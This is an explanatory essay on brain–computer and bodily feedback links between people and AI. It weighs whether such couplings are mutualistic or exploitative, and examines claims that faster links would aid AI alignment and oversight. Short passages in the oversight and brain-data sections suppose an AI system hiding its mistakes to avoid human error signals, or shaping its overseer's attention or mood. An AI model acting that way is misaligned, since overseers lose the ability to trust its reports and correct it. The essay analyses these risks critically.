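# Human bodies and brains as two-way channels for AI, and whether such a coupling would be mutual or exploitative

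## What a two-way bodily channel is, and what symbiosis means

A two-way bodily channel is a link through which a machine both receives signals from a person's body or brain and alters those signals. Some epilepsy implants already do this in a simple form. They record the brain's electrical activity and deliver a pulse of current when they detect the start of a seizure. Some researchers and companies want to couple people in a similar way to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which would sense a person continuously and respond from moment to moment. Whether that can work is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, because the proposals range from pulse and sweat to experience itself. Whether it would be good for the person is a separate question. Advocates often call the relation a symbiosis, but in biology that term includes parasitic relationships as well as mutually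 beneficial ones.

### Signals, neural activity and experience

Bodily signals are the easiest for a machine to measure. A cheap sensor in a wristband or a camera can detect changes in heart rate, pupil size and how well the skin conducts electricity, which varies with sweat. Neural activity is the electrical and chemical signalling of the nervous system. Electrodes on the scalp record it as an electroencephalogram (EEG), a blurred sum of signals from a great many cells. Electrodes that surgeons place on or in the brain record smaller groups of cells, sometimes single ones. Experience is what the person feels, such as irritation or boredom. No instrument measures it, so researchers ask people about it or infer it from their bodies, brains and behaviour.

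That inference causes much of the difficulty, because the same signal can have different causes. A racing heart can come from fear, delight or climbing stairs. Pupils widen under mental effort and in dim light. Brain recordings require the same inference. An EEG pattern can be treated as a sign of boredom only after somebody has compared it with what bored people report or do, and the comparison may fail for a new person or task. When a company announces that its device "senses frustration", the device normally measures sweat or voltage, and a statistical model fitted to other people's data labels the measurement. Sensors cannot settle whether a machine could ever use the experience itself, rather than its traces.

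### Reading, writing and the closed loop

Reading means measuring bodily or neural signals and inferring something from them. Electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, allow a paralysed person to steer a cursor by attempting to move a hand. This is an example of a brain–computer interface, a device that measures brain activity and turns it into an output. Some of these devices also stimulate the brain. Reading is also possible without electrodes. For example, a dashboard camera tracks a driver's gaze and eyelids, and software infers drowsiness from them. The drooping eyelid is an implicit signal, meaning that the driver gives it off without intending to communicate.

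Writing means changing bodily or neural activity on purpose. A cochlear implant writes through electrodes, turning sound into small currents that stimulate the auditory nerve. A wristband writes through the ordinary senses if it vibrates in a slow rhythm and the wearer's breathing comes to match it. Everything a person sees or hears changes the brain somehow, so without the requirement of purpose, almost any object could count as writing. The wristband counts because its designers intend to change the wearer's breathing, whereas a watch is meant only to show the time.

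A closed loop joins the two. The machine reads, acts, reads the effect of its action and adjusts. As an invented example, take a tutoring program that tries to keep a student from getting frustrated:

1. The student puts on a wristband that measures pulse and skin conductance. The program records a few quiet minutes as a baseline, because people differ a lot at rest.
2. Skin conductance climbs, and the student enters the same wrong answer for the third time. A model trained on earlier students puts the chance of frustration at 80 per cent, above the threshold that the designers chose.
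3. The program offers a hint.
4. The program goes on measuring for two minutes and compares the new estimate with the old one.
5. If the estimate has fallen, the program stores the hint as something that works for this student. If it has not, the program tries an easier problem, or leaves the student in peace.

The fourth step closes the loop. Without it, the program would only give hints when triggered. The condition that a loop is set to produce, keep or avoid is its target state, which here is a low level of frustration. This example has two weaknesses (the psychologist Stephen Fairclough has analysed loops of this type at length). First, the program checks only its own estimate of the student's frustration. A student who gives up and stares out of the window will calm down, and the program will count that as a success. Second, the target may be the wrong one, since the student might learn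 more by staying annoyed for another ten minutes. The target is chosen by the operator, meaning the company, clinic or employer that runs the system, and the operator may want something other than what the student wants.

### How much a person can convey

Engineers have a standard measure for the reading half of a brain–computer interface. Suppose that four squares flicker on a screen, each at its own rate. The person looks at one of them, the EEG over the back of the head picks up the matching rhythm, and software names the square. If N is the number of choices and P the probability that the software names the right one, each selection conveys

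B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question with even odds. *Brain computer interface (BCI) operation optimizing information transfer rates* credits the formula to a 1980 work by Pierce. The field mostly knows it from Jonathan Wolpaw and his co-workers, who popularised it around 2000.

The first term is the uncertainty before the selection, and the other two subtract the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With N = 4, the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With P = 0.9, the second is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9, or about −0.14, and the third is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/3), or about −0.49. The total is about 1.37 bits per selection. At 20 selections a minute, the person conveys about 27 bits a minute, or 0.46 bits a second. Pure guessing (P = 0.25) gives zero. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies the same formula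 to a system with ten targets and four seconds per selection, and gets a ceiling of about 0.83 bits a second even if the software makes no errors.

The time per selection has to include everything the person does. *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test*, a study of flicker-based interfaces, adds half a second to each simulated selection for moving the eyes to the next target. At 20 selections a minute, that would leave two and a half seconds of usable recording per selection.

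The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to want any of the choices, that accuracy is the same for all of them, and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* points out that these assumptions greatly reduce the data needed, but the formula can give odd results when they don't hold. It also ignores how people actually communicate, so *World's fastest brain-computer interface* favours measures that account for deleting mistakes. One of these, correct letters per minute, multiplies the selection rate by 2P − 1, where P is accuracy. At 90 per cent accuracy, 20 selections a minute yield 16 correct letters. At 50 per cent they yield none, because half the selections are wrong and each of those takes another selection to delete. The bits formula still gives about 0.2 bits per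 selection for a four-choice device at that accuracy.

A decoder's accuracy can also be misleading when its vocabulary is small. In *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones (2026) imagine a user who may want any of 1,000 equally likely words. A decoder that covers only 50 of them, but identifies those without error, conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, because the intended word is outside its vocabulary 95 per cent of the time. A decoder that covers all 1,000 and identifies half of them correctly conveys 3.98 bits. They correct for this by multiplying the information conveyed within the vocabulary by the probability that the vocabulary contains the intended word.

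All of these measures compare what the person meant to select with what the machine put out. They don't measure how much the signal reveals about the person. Somebody who wears a pulse sensor day and night makes no selections to count, but the recording may show when the wearer slept, exercised or fell ill. The EEG behind the four flickering squares may also carry traces of fatigue that are unrelated to which square the person wanted. The same mathematics could measure how much a recording reduces uncertainty about, say, the wearer's health, but that would be a different quantity, and it could be large even when the selection rate is low. The selection rate also doesn't measure how well a machine can write to the body.

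### Two origins: Licklider's partnership and NASA's loop

The idea of a close partnership with computers goes back to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). J. C. R. Licklider tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. He argued that a computer could take over such work while the person was still shaping the problem. This would require much tighter coupling than was usual at the time, when a user handed in a program and waited for the printout. People would set the goals and judge the results, "at least in the early years".

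Licklider hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly", but his article described a shared drawing surface, wall displays and speech recognition, with no bodily sensing. He wrote that people are "noisy, narrow-band devices" whose nervous systems nevertheless have very many channels active at once. Later engineers would give a similar reason for bypassing the keyboard. He also distinguished his partnership from large automated systems in which "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped", and he refused to call those systems symbiotic.

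The bodily loop came from aviation research. Automation leaves a pilot with little to do except watch, and people who only watch lose track of what is going on. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), working at NASA's Langley Research Center, described in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* a system that used EEG to adjust how much of a flight-like task a person did by hand. They called this a biocybernetic loop. Freeman (1995) wrote in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, a replication for NASA, that others had discussed the concept by 1981 but hardly anyone had reported how such a system would behave.

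Under negative feedback, the loop countered changes in the engagement index. The computer took over the tracking task when the index rose and returned it to the person, who used a joystick, when the index fell. Positive feedback reversed these rules, pushing the index further in the direction it was already moving. Pope and colleagues used this contrast to compare candidate indices. If an index tracks engagement, and handing over the task changes engagement, the loop should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback. The index that best met this test was power in the beta band (fast rhythms associated with arousal) divided by the combined power in the slower alpha and theta bands.

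The earlier study had six subjects. Freeman ran 36, updated the index every two seconds, and again found that beta/(alpha + theta) best separated negative from positive feedback. Tracking was also better under negative feedback, with an average error of 11.07 against 12.03, though technical problems left performance data for only 18 people. The comparison shows that a steadying loop is better than a destabilising one, but not whether it is better than no loop, because every block of trials used one or the other. Negative feedback should also have held all the brain rhythms near a middle value, but it failed to do so for beta and theta. Freeman suspected this was because the loop used the index's slope instead of its level.

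These small studies contain the whole two-way arrangement. The computer read neural activity, wrote through the ordinary senses by giving the person work or taking it away, and then read the result. The students selected nothing with their brain signals, so their communication through those signals would be zero under the bits formula, but the signals still determined what they had to do next. The human sets the goals in Licklider's partnership, but in these studies the experimenters set the target, "engagement" meant whatever the ratio measured, and nobody asked the students how engaged they felt or wished to be. NASA remained interested, and *Biocybernetic Adaptation Strategies*, by Stephens, Dehais and colleagues, again including Pope, starts from the observation that people using machines continually adapt to the system's requirements, and looks at ways for the machine to adapt in return.

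### Symbiosis in biology and in writing about machines

In biology, symbiosis means that two unlike organisms live in close association, whether or not both gain. Anton de Bary used the word in that broad sense in 1879, as Inga, Ruess and colleagues (2021) note in *Human-machine Symbiosis*. Biologists classify these associations by outcome. In mutualism, both parties gain on balance. In commensalism, one gains and the other is unaffected, as with many barnacles that ride on whales. In parasitism, one gains by harming the other, as a tapeworm does. Mutualism involves losses too. A fig tree loses some seed to the wasp larvae that feed inside its ovaries, but in return the wasp carries its pollen.

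A relation is obligate for a party that cannot do without it and facultative for one that can. The relation between the fig and its wasp is obligate for both. A tapeworm's relation with its host is obligate for the tapeworm, but the host would be better off without it. Dependence is not evidence of benefit, since a person could come to rely completely on a device that does them more harm than good.

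Writers on machines, starting with Licklider, tend to blur these distinctions. He took a neutral definition from Webster's dictionary, the "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms", but his example was the fig and the wasp, which he called a "productive and thriving partnership". Later readers took the word in the sense of his example. Inga and colleagues take him to mean a union from which both sides benefit. They find no agreed sense of the word in the engineering literature, and reserve it for the highest form of physical coupling, which they define as including better joint performance and the best experience for the user. They also hold that the person should always be able to switch the machine off, which would keep the relation facultative on the human side. Eluyefa (2016), in *Human Computer Symbiosis*, opens by defining symbiosis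 as mutual benefit and a page later includes parasitism in it. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, uses the word for a partnership in which person and machine each adapt to the other. Mutual adaptation does not imply mutual benefit, since parasites and their hosts also adapt to each other.

If benefit is part of the definition, calling a system symbiotic assumes that it benefits its user. In the biological sense, symbiosis means only that two parties are closely coupled, and who gains or loses is a separate question. That question is harder to answer for machines than for figs and wasps, because biologists measure gains in survival and offspring, and it is disputed whether an AI system can gain anything for itself. Its operator clearly can, for example through fees, data or a more productive workforce. Even if both sides gain, the coupling could still be exploitative, because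 it is possible to take unfair advantage of someone who also benefits.

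## Published proposals for coupling people and AI through the body

Most people who propose a bodily link between humans and AI expect the human to benefit, but they disagree about how it would affect that person's control. The psychologist Stephen Fairclough thinks close coupling takes some control away from the user. Several advocates of fast brain links believe coupling will let people keep control as AI improves.

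### Fairclough's machine with an agenda

Fairclough (2015), in *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis*, notes that a person can look up how much memory a computer is using, but the computer has no data on the person's state. He would correct this imbalance with implicit signals from the brain and body, which are always available. The software would respond to these signals by, for example, offering help or switching to calmer music. Fairclough expects users to gain software that fits them, and technology to gain by learning from the people it is coupled to. He built nothing new for the article and relies on loops that others had made for workload monitoring, games and attention training, and on the NASA work of the 1990s.

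The agenda is the loop's target state, and the controller is the part that chooses responses to reach that state. Fairclough gives the example of a game that adapts to keep its player so engaged that the player doesn't sleep. He also points out that the user's manager and family, and the company that supplied the system, may all have a stake in the target. A loop that raises productivity could "enfranchise the board of directors whilst enslaving their employees".

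In the earlier example, Fairclough would call the tutoring program's offer of a hint first-order adaptation and its check on whether the hint worked second-order adaptation. Over many rounds, the controller gives each response a value for this particular user, which changes how likely it is to pick that response. Fairclough expects the early responses to be generic and sometimes inappropriate. They should suit the user better with use, but over the years the stored preferences will go out of date because people gain skill, get used to their favourite responses and grow older.

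The user has to cede some control because the controller learns by trying things out, so it can't be wholly predictable. The user decides whether to start, and after that the system makes changes that nobody requested. Fairclough thinks the benefits justify this, but he acknowledges three risks. People may lose skills that the loop takes over, as drivers might. They may understand themselves less well, because the loop reduces their experience to a few numbers that they may mistake for a faithful picture of themselves. They may also lose autonomy to a system that acts on them all day.

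Fairclough borrows a possible safeguard from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wanted a human arbitrator to correct a learning machine at regular intervals. He suggests that bodily signals could provide this correction continuously if they were sensitive and reliable enough, but he doubts that they meet that standard outside the laboratory. Even reliable signals could not replace an arbitrator's ability to object that the goal itself is wrong.

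Fairclough ends with five conditions for designers:

1. The user can switch off the adaptation at any time.
2. The user can enable or disable individual responses by hand.
3. The responses fit the user's goals and values.
4. Second-order monitoring checks that the responses are desirable from the user's point of view.
5. Designers teach users how the system works, so that they have grounds for trusting it.

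Users could verify the off switch and the editable list. The third condition is much harder to verify, and the fourth relies on the same sensors for verification. Fairclough names privacy as a risk, yet none of the conditions covers who may keep the data. They also assume that the user is free to use the off switch, which may not be true of an employee whose manager can see that it is off.

### From shared experience to clinical implants

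*Enhancing Human Capabilities through Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence with Shared Sensory Experiences* (2023) proposes an AI system that would receive a person's experiences through several sensory channels and store them in memory units to support the long-term development of both the system and the person. In return, the person would get personalised assistance and "enhancement". The paper aims for a mutually beneficial relation, but it is a position article without experimental or theoretical results, so the benefit has not been demonstrated. The experiences would also be shared only in a limited sense, since a camera on someone's glasses can pass on the view of a sunset without the person's pleasure in it.

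m3data's *The Framework*, one person's untested proposal for "somatic" (bodily) AI safety, treats ordinary conversation with a chatbot as a coupling. It proposes recording the user's heart rate and breathing alongside the text and looking for patterns in how they vary together. Some patterns would indicate a productive exchange, and others a user who is gradually deferring to the model. A safety layer would then adjust the model's behaviour, so the system would influence the user through words on a screen. It's a reasonable hypothesis that a chatbot's effect on someone depends on more than the text it produces, but the detection methods are still unreleased, so nobody else can check whether the patterns exist.

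*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay on MIT's computing site, makes a much narrower case, supporting AI only in clinically supervised devices and excluding consumer gadgets and enhancement. It concentrates on two kinds of existing device. Speech implants record from the motor areas of people who can no longer speak, and software turns their attempts to speak into text or a synthetic voice. Adaptive deep brain stimulators record rhythms linked to the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and adjust the current they deliver. The intended benefits go first to patients, then to the families and health systems that care for them, and eventually to neuroscience, which would get recordings it could not otherwise obtain. The essay argues that withholding such a device from someone who is fully conscious and cannot speak is not a neutral choice.

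The essay also describes three risks that AI adds to the usual dangers of surgery. A decoder may give wrong output with high confidence when fatigue, new medication or an ageing electrode changes the signal. A stimulator that keeps learning may drift from the behaviour regulators approved without anybody noticing. A loop that already adjusts mood in depressed patients could also be set to nudge other people, and the author thinks no practical obstacle prevents this. The proposed safeguards are technical. The device should decode signals on the implant or a nearby hub and send out only commands. A learning stimulator should stay within approved limits of voltage and frequency, and clinicians should be able to restore any earlier version of it.

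The essay's most original safeguard is a limit on where in the brain a commercial device may decode from. Devices could decode from motor areas, because activity there reflects an attempt to produce output, but would need separate consent for areas involved in memory or spontaneous thought. This limit suits speech implants, provided that motor areas are fairly inactive when people talk silently to themselves, which researchers can test. It suits the essay's other applications less well, since a stimulator for depression has to track mood, which isn't an attempted movement.

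*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes medical from non-medical uses. It calls for a halt to non-medical implants until researchers properly understand their effects on the mind, and proposes a compulsory "Mental Impact Assessment". The next group of proposals depends on non-medical use, because it needs large numbers of healthy people to use brain interfaces.

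### The case for a faster link

Alignment, in AI research, means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. In his manifesto *Phase Lock* (October 2026), Pugnet argues that brain–computer interfaces are among the main ways to achieve it. AI capability is growing fast, he writes, while people still steer it with keyboards, screens and clicks. He calls this mismatch the bandwidth problem. He expects alignment-by-control, which constrains the machine from outside, to work for only a few more years. The only kind he expects to last is alignment-by-integration, which connects human values and intentions directly to the machine. He concludes that people can still set the terms, but only during a brief "Phase Lock Window".

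Pugnet wants brain interfaces to provide a blueprint for an aligned intelligence, based on the brain, to supply training data so that AI learns people's preferences from their brains instead of their writing, and to widen the channel between mind and machine. He expects this to benefit humanity at large, which he thinks would otherwise lose its say in the future. His manifesto contains an argument and dated predictions, but it doesn't present a device. He includes a chapter called "The Case Against the Case" and another on what could go wrong with mind reading at scale, so he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

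His title is a problem for his argument because, in both of the technical senses he explains, one thing follows another. In electronics, a phase-locked circuit anchors itself to a master reference, and in physics, an oscillator binds its rhythm to an external force. If AI is the faster and stronger party, locking on could mean that people adapt to it, which is the outcome he fears. His timetable is also open to question. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports participants' worry that neurotechnology hardware might take longer to develop than artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work), in which case the window would close before anybody had the link.

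Pugnet's argument has well-known predecessors. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, suggested in a 2017 talk in Dubai that a high-bandwidth interface might create a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence, and perhaps solve the problem of controlling AI. At Neuralink's public launch in 2019, he added that even benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast interface would give them the option of merging with it. McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, also argues that the risks of AI are a reason to speed up work on brain interfaces.

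Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different reason in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*. He expected conflict between two species that both want to dominate, and thought a merger was probably the best case for humans because it would put everybody on one team. He counted both electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot as ways to merge. His argument therefore depends more on shared interests than on the speed of the link. But even a fast connection doesn't guarantee shared interests, since a parasite is connected to its host and benefits at the host's expense.

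### Merge Labs and its backers

Altman has since co-founded a company to work on such a link. Merge Labs raised $252 million in its first round, and Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) lists Altman, OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve, among the investors. For comparison, PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) puts Neuralink's total at $1.24 billion over five rounds. Merge's team includes the Caltech scientist Mikhail Shapiro, the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, and two researchers from a non-profit then called Forest Neurotech, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo.

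Merge plans to decode brain activity with ultrasound. The Forest team had already tried ultrasound on patients in the United States and detected signals related to hearing in people with brain injuries. Bridge Neurotech, a rival from the same non-profit, bounces high-frequency sound off moving red blood cells to measure blood flow, which rises and falls with neural activity but lags behind it by a second or more. If Merge uses the same signal, its device could pick up a lot of detail but react slowly, a drawback for a company whose appeal rests partly on speed.

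Infobae reported that, as of October 2026, Merge had not disclosed which medical or commercial applications it would offer. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, the device would send back to the brain. TecnoAndroid's *Coherence Neuro* reports that OpenAI invested because brain interfaces would give anyone a natural, human-centred way to interact with AI. This claim is about convenience and is more modest than Musk's. OpenAI also announced that it would work with Merge on scientific AI models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026). Altman therefore has a stake in both the AI and the brain interface.

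### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, dispute the bandwidth argument because they think the bottleneck is the person, not the connection. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) they estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in something like a billion. A skilled typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, which is 10 keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. Speech at 160 words a minute comes to about 13 by the same calculation. They find similar rates in tasks as different as memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube and playing video games. They predict that if Musk wired his brain to a computer, it would communicate at about the same rate, so he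 might as well use a telephone.

The estimate of 10 bits a second depends on what one counts. If all 26 letters and the space bar were equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, and the typist would reach nearly 48 bits a second. But typists slow down sharply when the text is random, so the lower figure is fair. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raise a more serious objection in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), arguing that the estimate leaves out the unconscious work of controlling a body, such as keeping one's balance or handling an object. This is a good reason not to treat 10 bits a second as the speed of the brain. It weakens the bandwidth argument less, because that argument is about people conveying goals and decisions to a machine, which the estimate does cover.

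Results from implants are so far consistent with the estimate. Neuralink reports a record of 11.32 bits a second for moving a cursor, but Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that the number comes from the company and that laboratories use different tasks. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an enthusiasts' report, puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits a second. Matching a mouse is a large gain for someone with paralysis but adds almost nothing for someone who can already use one. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits a second, but that is the device's transfer rate on a benchmark, and a device can transmit signals much faster than a person can decide what to do.

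A brain interface could still improve on the keyboard by cutting out the time that muscles take, and it might pick up intentions that are tedious to put into words, such as the exact shape of a curve. But a person makes only a limited number of decisions per second. Once a device has conveyed all of them, any further bits must be implicit signals rather than instructions. These may be moods, reactions or half-formed ideas, and they could be useful to a machine.

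### Faster communication and better oversight

Even a much faster link would help people control AI only if slow communication were the reason they might lose control. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can write and run code without anyone approving each step. If a hundred agents each produce 50 words a second, their combined output is 5,000 words a second. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes to read one second's output. An implant that tripled that person's reading speed would cut this to almost seven minutes, so they still couldn't follow everything. The overseer has to rely on samples, summaries or other software that does the checking, and the quality of the oversight depends on how good those are.

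The most important instruction, "stop", takes one bit, and a button can deliver it. The overseer may not know that something has gone wrong, may lack the expertise to recognise it, or may be using a system that won't actually halt. None of these problems is caused by low bandwidth. Speed matters more when a person has to steer moment by moment, as with a robotic arm, than when agents work for hours by themselves, which is the situation that worries Pugnet.

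A defender of the bandwidth argument could reply that the hard part is specifying what people want, and that nobody can type out all their preferences. This seems right, and a richer signal might help an AI system guess better. But guessing accurately what people want is different from being answerable to them. A system that guessed very accurately could ask less often, and people might then see less of what it was doing.

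Oversight is useful because the overseer can reach a conclusion that the system did not supply. If the link also writes to the overseer's body or brain, and the system can change their attention or mood, their approval becomes weaker evidence that things are going well. Fairclough treated some loss of control as necessary for a responsive loop. Advocates of higher bandwidth would need to explain how a loop with more capable AI could give control back, and pointing to a higher data rate doesn't explain it.

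### Brain data as training material

The simplest way AI developers could use brain recordings is to train better decoders. Neuralink has collected more than 50,000 hours of neural activity from its trial participants, most of it without labels for what the person was trying to do. According to Chip.pl, the company now trains software to find recurring patterns in these recordings, so the software needs fewer labelled examples from each user. Participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week on calibration, and some now need about 10. In this case, both the company and the people who supply the data benefit.

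A developer can also start with a language model already trained on text and adjust it with brain data. Meta did this for Brain2Qwerty v2, a system that uses the magnetic fields of people's brains to reconstruct the sentences they are typing. The recordings came from nine volunteers who each typed for ten hours, producing about 22,000 sentences in total. Meta's system uses the language model to read the brain, whereas the safety proposals would use brain data to improve the model.

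Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, review that idea among several others from neuroscience. They suggest that a model with internal representations closer to human ones might learn from fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations. They describe many of these proposals as embryonic, and they don't assume that a brain-like system would be safe. They recommend copying selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, because humans also wage war and favour their own groups. This weakens Pugnet's suggestion that the brain is a blueprint for an aligned intelligence, since somebody would still have to choose which parts to copy.

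It's also unclear what a resemblance between a model and a brain would show. The Foresight Institute's *Ninon Lizé Masclef* describes a project to measure the "cognitive distance" between AI systems and human imagination and use it as a safety test. But Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that a match between a language model's representations and brain activity can narrow down the possible mechanisms without identifying one. He is writing about the science of language, but the point applies with more force to safety, because two systems could represent a scene in the same way and have different goals.

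Brain signals could also replace the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Usually, a rater reads two answers and picks the better one, which yields at most one bit of information for several minutes of reading. Thorsten Zander, who coined the term "passive brain–computer interface" for devices that read a mental state without any effort by the user, wants to record the rater's brain reactions continuously instead. On a podcast summarised in Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here's how*, he calls his field's work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem". He co-founded a company that makes passive brain–computer interfaces. He also warns that social networks could use unconscious brain reactions to manipulate people, and doubts that regulation alone would prevent it.

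Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia have built a version of this feedback loop, which they call Neural Value Alignment. The Russian-language report *Учёные научили ИИ получать обратную связь об ошибках напрямую из мозга человека* (2026) illustrates it with a person asking an assistant for water. If the assistant brings coffee, it has the wrong goal, and the person's brain produces a reward prediction error. If it walks to the kitchen tap although there is a bottle on the table, the goal is right but the method is wrong, and the brain produces a state prediction error. A model trained on EEG distinguishes the two errors, and the AI system then revises its goal or its method. So far the researchers have demonstrated this only in simulations.

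The experiment addresses the ambiguity that one action can serve many goals. Its use for oversight is limited because the brain can only register an error that the person notices. A fault hidden in a thousand lines of code would produce no signal. The brain may also react to an action that was surprising but correct. And if developers reward a system for avoiding error signals, the system can score well either by doing the task properly or by hiding its mistakes.

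The amount of data is another constraint. At 10 bits a second, Neuralink's 50,000 hours would contain at most about 225 megabytes of deliberate human output, while developers train language models on many terabytes of text. The raw recordings are far larger, and advocates are betting that the additional data includes something valuable that text lacks. Nobody has yet shown that this data makes a general-purpose AI system safer.

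OpenAI's venture fund has invested in Coherence Neuro, which is developing an implant to detect and treat brain tumours. According to TecnoAndroid, Coherence's chief executive, Ben Woodington, said AI companies seem to share his view that brain data will prove valuable. Infobae reports that he also said the agreements give OpenAI no access to Coherence's brain or health data, an assurance that applies only to Coherence.

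*Superintelligence, Superintimate* offers the most developed proposal for handling such data. An independent trustee would hold the recordings on the patients' behalf, and developers would train shared models without gathering the raw data in one place. Patients could restrict what their recordings are used for, and could opt out. Opting out would work better for future models than for existing ones, because withdrawing a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

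## Philosophical arguments on whether a machine could share human experience

An AI system trained on brain recordings uses signals that accompany experience. Whether it could use the experience itself depends on what "use" means, and people who write about merging with machines often conflate three claims. The prediction claim is that the machine can infer what a person feels. The stronger causal claim is that the person's feeling affects what the machine does. The sharing claim is that the machine has the feeling too, either as a similar feeling of its own or as a single feeling that belongs to both.

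### What would establish each claim

Researchers can test the prediction claim by comparing the machine's predictions with the reports of people whose data wasn't used to train it. Accurate predictions don't show how the machine made them. For example, a hospital program given only the time of each patient's last painkiller might predict their pain quite well.

Testing the causal claim requires changing the feeling, keeping everything else as constant as possible and checking whether the machine behaves differently. The hospital program would fail this test, because it would keep following the clock if a patient's pain suddenly stopped. The claim also assumes that feelings have effects. Materialists can accept this because they think feelings are physical states of the brain. Epiphenomenalists reject it because they think experience is a by-product of brain activity that causes nothing. But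 on their view pain doesn't make people cry out either, so they have no more reason to doubt that a feeling affects a machine than that it affects the person's own voice.

No agreed test exists for whether a machine could share human experience. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) explains why the two obvious approaches fall short. A behavioural test may pass a system that acts as if it had feelings but has none, and a test that looks for features of the human brain in the system's architecture may fail a system that is conscious in some other way. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed keeping an AI system away from much of the internet during development to see whether it would talk about its own experience unprompted. *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) objects that the concept of consciousness may be implicit in the statistics of ordinary language,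 so a language model could eventually pass anyway.

### What brain-to-brain links transmit

Engineers have already linked human brains in a limited way. In *BrainNet* (2018), Jiang, Stocco and colleagues had groups of three people play a game like Tetris. Two of them, the Senders, saw the whole screen. The third, the Receiver, had to decide whether to rotate a falling block but couldn't see the gap it had to fill. Each Sender chose "rotate" or "do not rotate" through an EEG interface with a flickering light for each option. A magnetic coil over the back of the Receiver's head then made the Receiver see a flash for "rotate" and nothing for "do not rotate". The Receiver answered through the same kind of interface, and the Senders had a second round to correct mistakes.

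The five groups got an average of 13 out of 16 trials right (81.25 per cent). The software falsified one Sender's message in ten of the 16 trials, and the Receivers gradually learned to rely on the other Sender. The Receivers' decisions carried 0.336 bits of information about the reliable Sender's decisions and 0.051 bits about the unreliable one's, compared with 1 bit for perfect communication.

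This was real communication between brains, but nobody shared a feeling. The Sender saw a block and a gap and stared at a light, and the Receiver saw a flash and knew what it stood for. A tap on the shoulder could have carried the same message. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes an "Internet of Thoughts" in which people and AI systems would exchange thoughts and emotions over future mobile networks, but this is still a vision. A faster link wouldn't be enough, because a data rate doesn't measure whether two parties have a feeling in common.

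### Hirstein's joined brains

The philosopher William Hirstein, in *Mindmelding* (2008), argues that a certain kind of connection could let one person experience another's conscious states directly. He is responding to an old argument against materialism, which holds that no physical states are private and all conscious states are private, so no conscious states are physical. Hirstein rejects the premise that all conscious states are private.

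Hirstein holds that our conscious picture of the world is mainly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain. The executive processes, which plan, decide and correct errors, are mainly in the prefrontal lobes, and he thinks they give us the sense that somebody is looking at the picture. Bundles of nerve fibres connect the two regions. In his thought experiment, surgeons disconnect person B's prefrontal lobes from B's own perceptual areas and connect them to person A's. B might then report having A's visual experiences and add that "what he calls 'red' is actually green!" Hirstein insists that B would be in contact with A's own representations, not a copy. He accepts that B couldn't have the whole of A's conscious state, because that would mean being A.

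Defenders of privacy think two subjects can't share a single feeling, however good the surgery. Thomas Nagel holds that every subjective phenomenon "is essentially connected with a single point of view". John Searle, a materialist, agrees that nobody can observe another person's subjectivity. If they are right, a machine could at best have a similar feeling of its own. Hirstein replies that a state can be conscious without anyone being aware of it, as with the feeling of shoes on your feet before you attend to them. One person's conscious state could then become something another person is aware of. But a critic can object that the feeling of the shoes wasn't conscious until you noticed it, and if that is right, Hirstein's reply fails.

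Nobody has carried out the experiment, and B's report wouldn't be conclusive. Hirstein expects the two brains to need a period of tuning, so if B reported a strange red, bad wiring might be the cause. The thought experiment also assumes that both parties have human brains. If a computer replaced B's prefrontal lobes, the argument wouldn't establish whether there was anyone to have the experience. It does suggest that the machine would at least have to interact with the activity in A's brain as prefrontal lobes do, rather than only record it.

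### The Hogan twins

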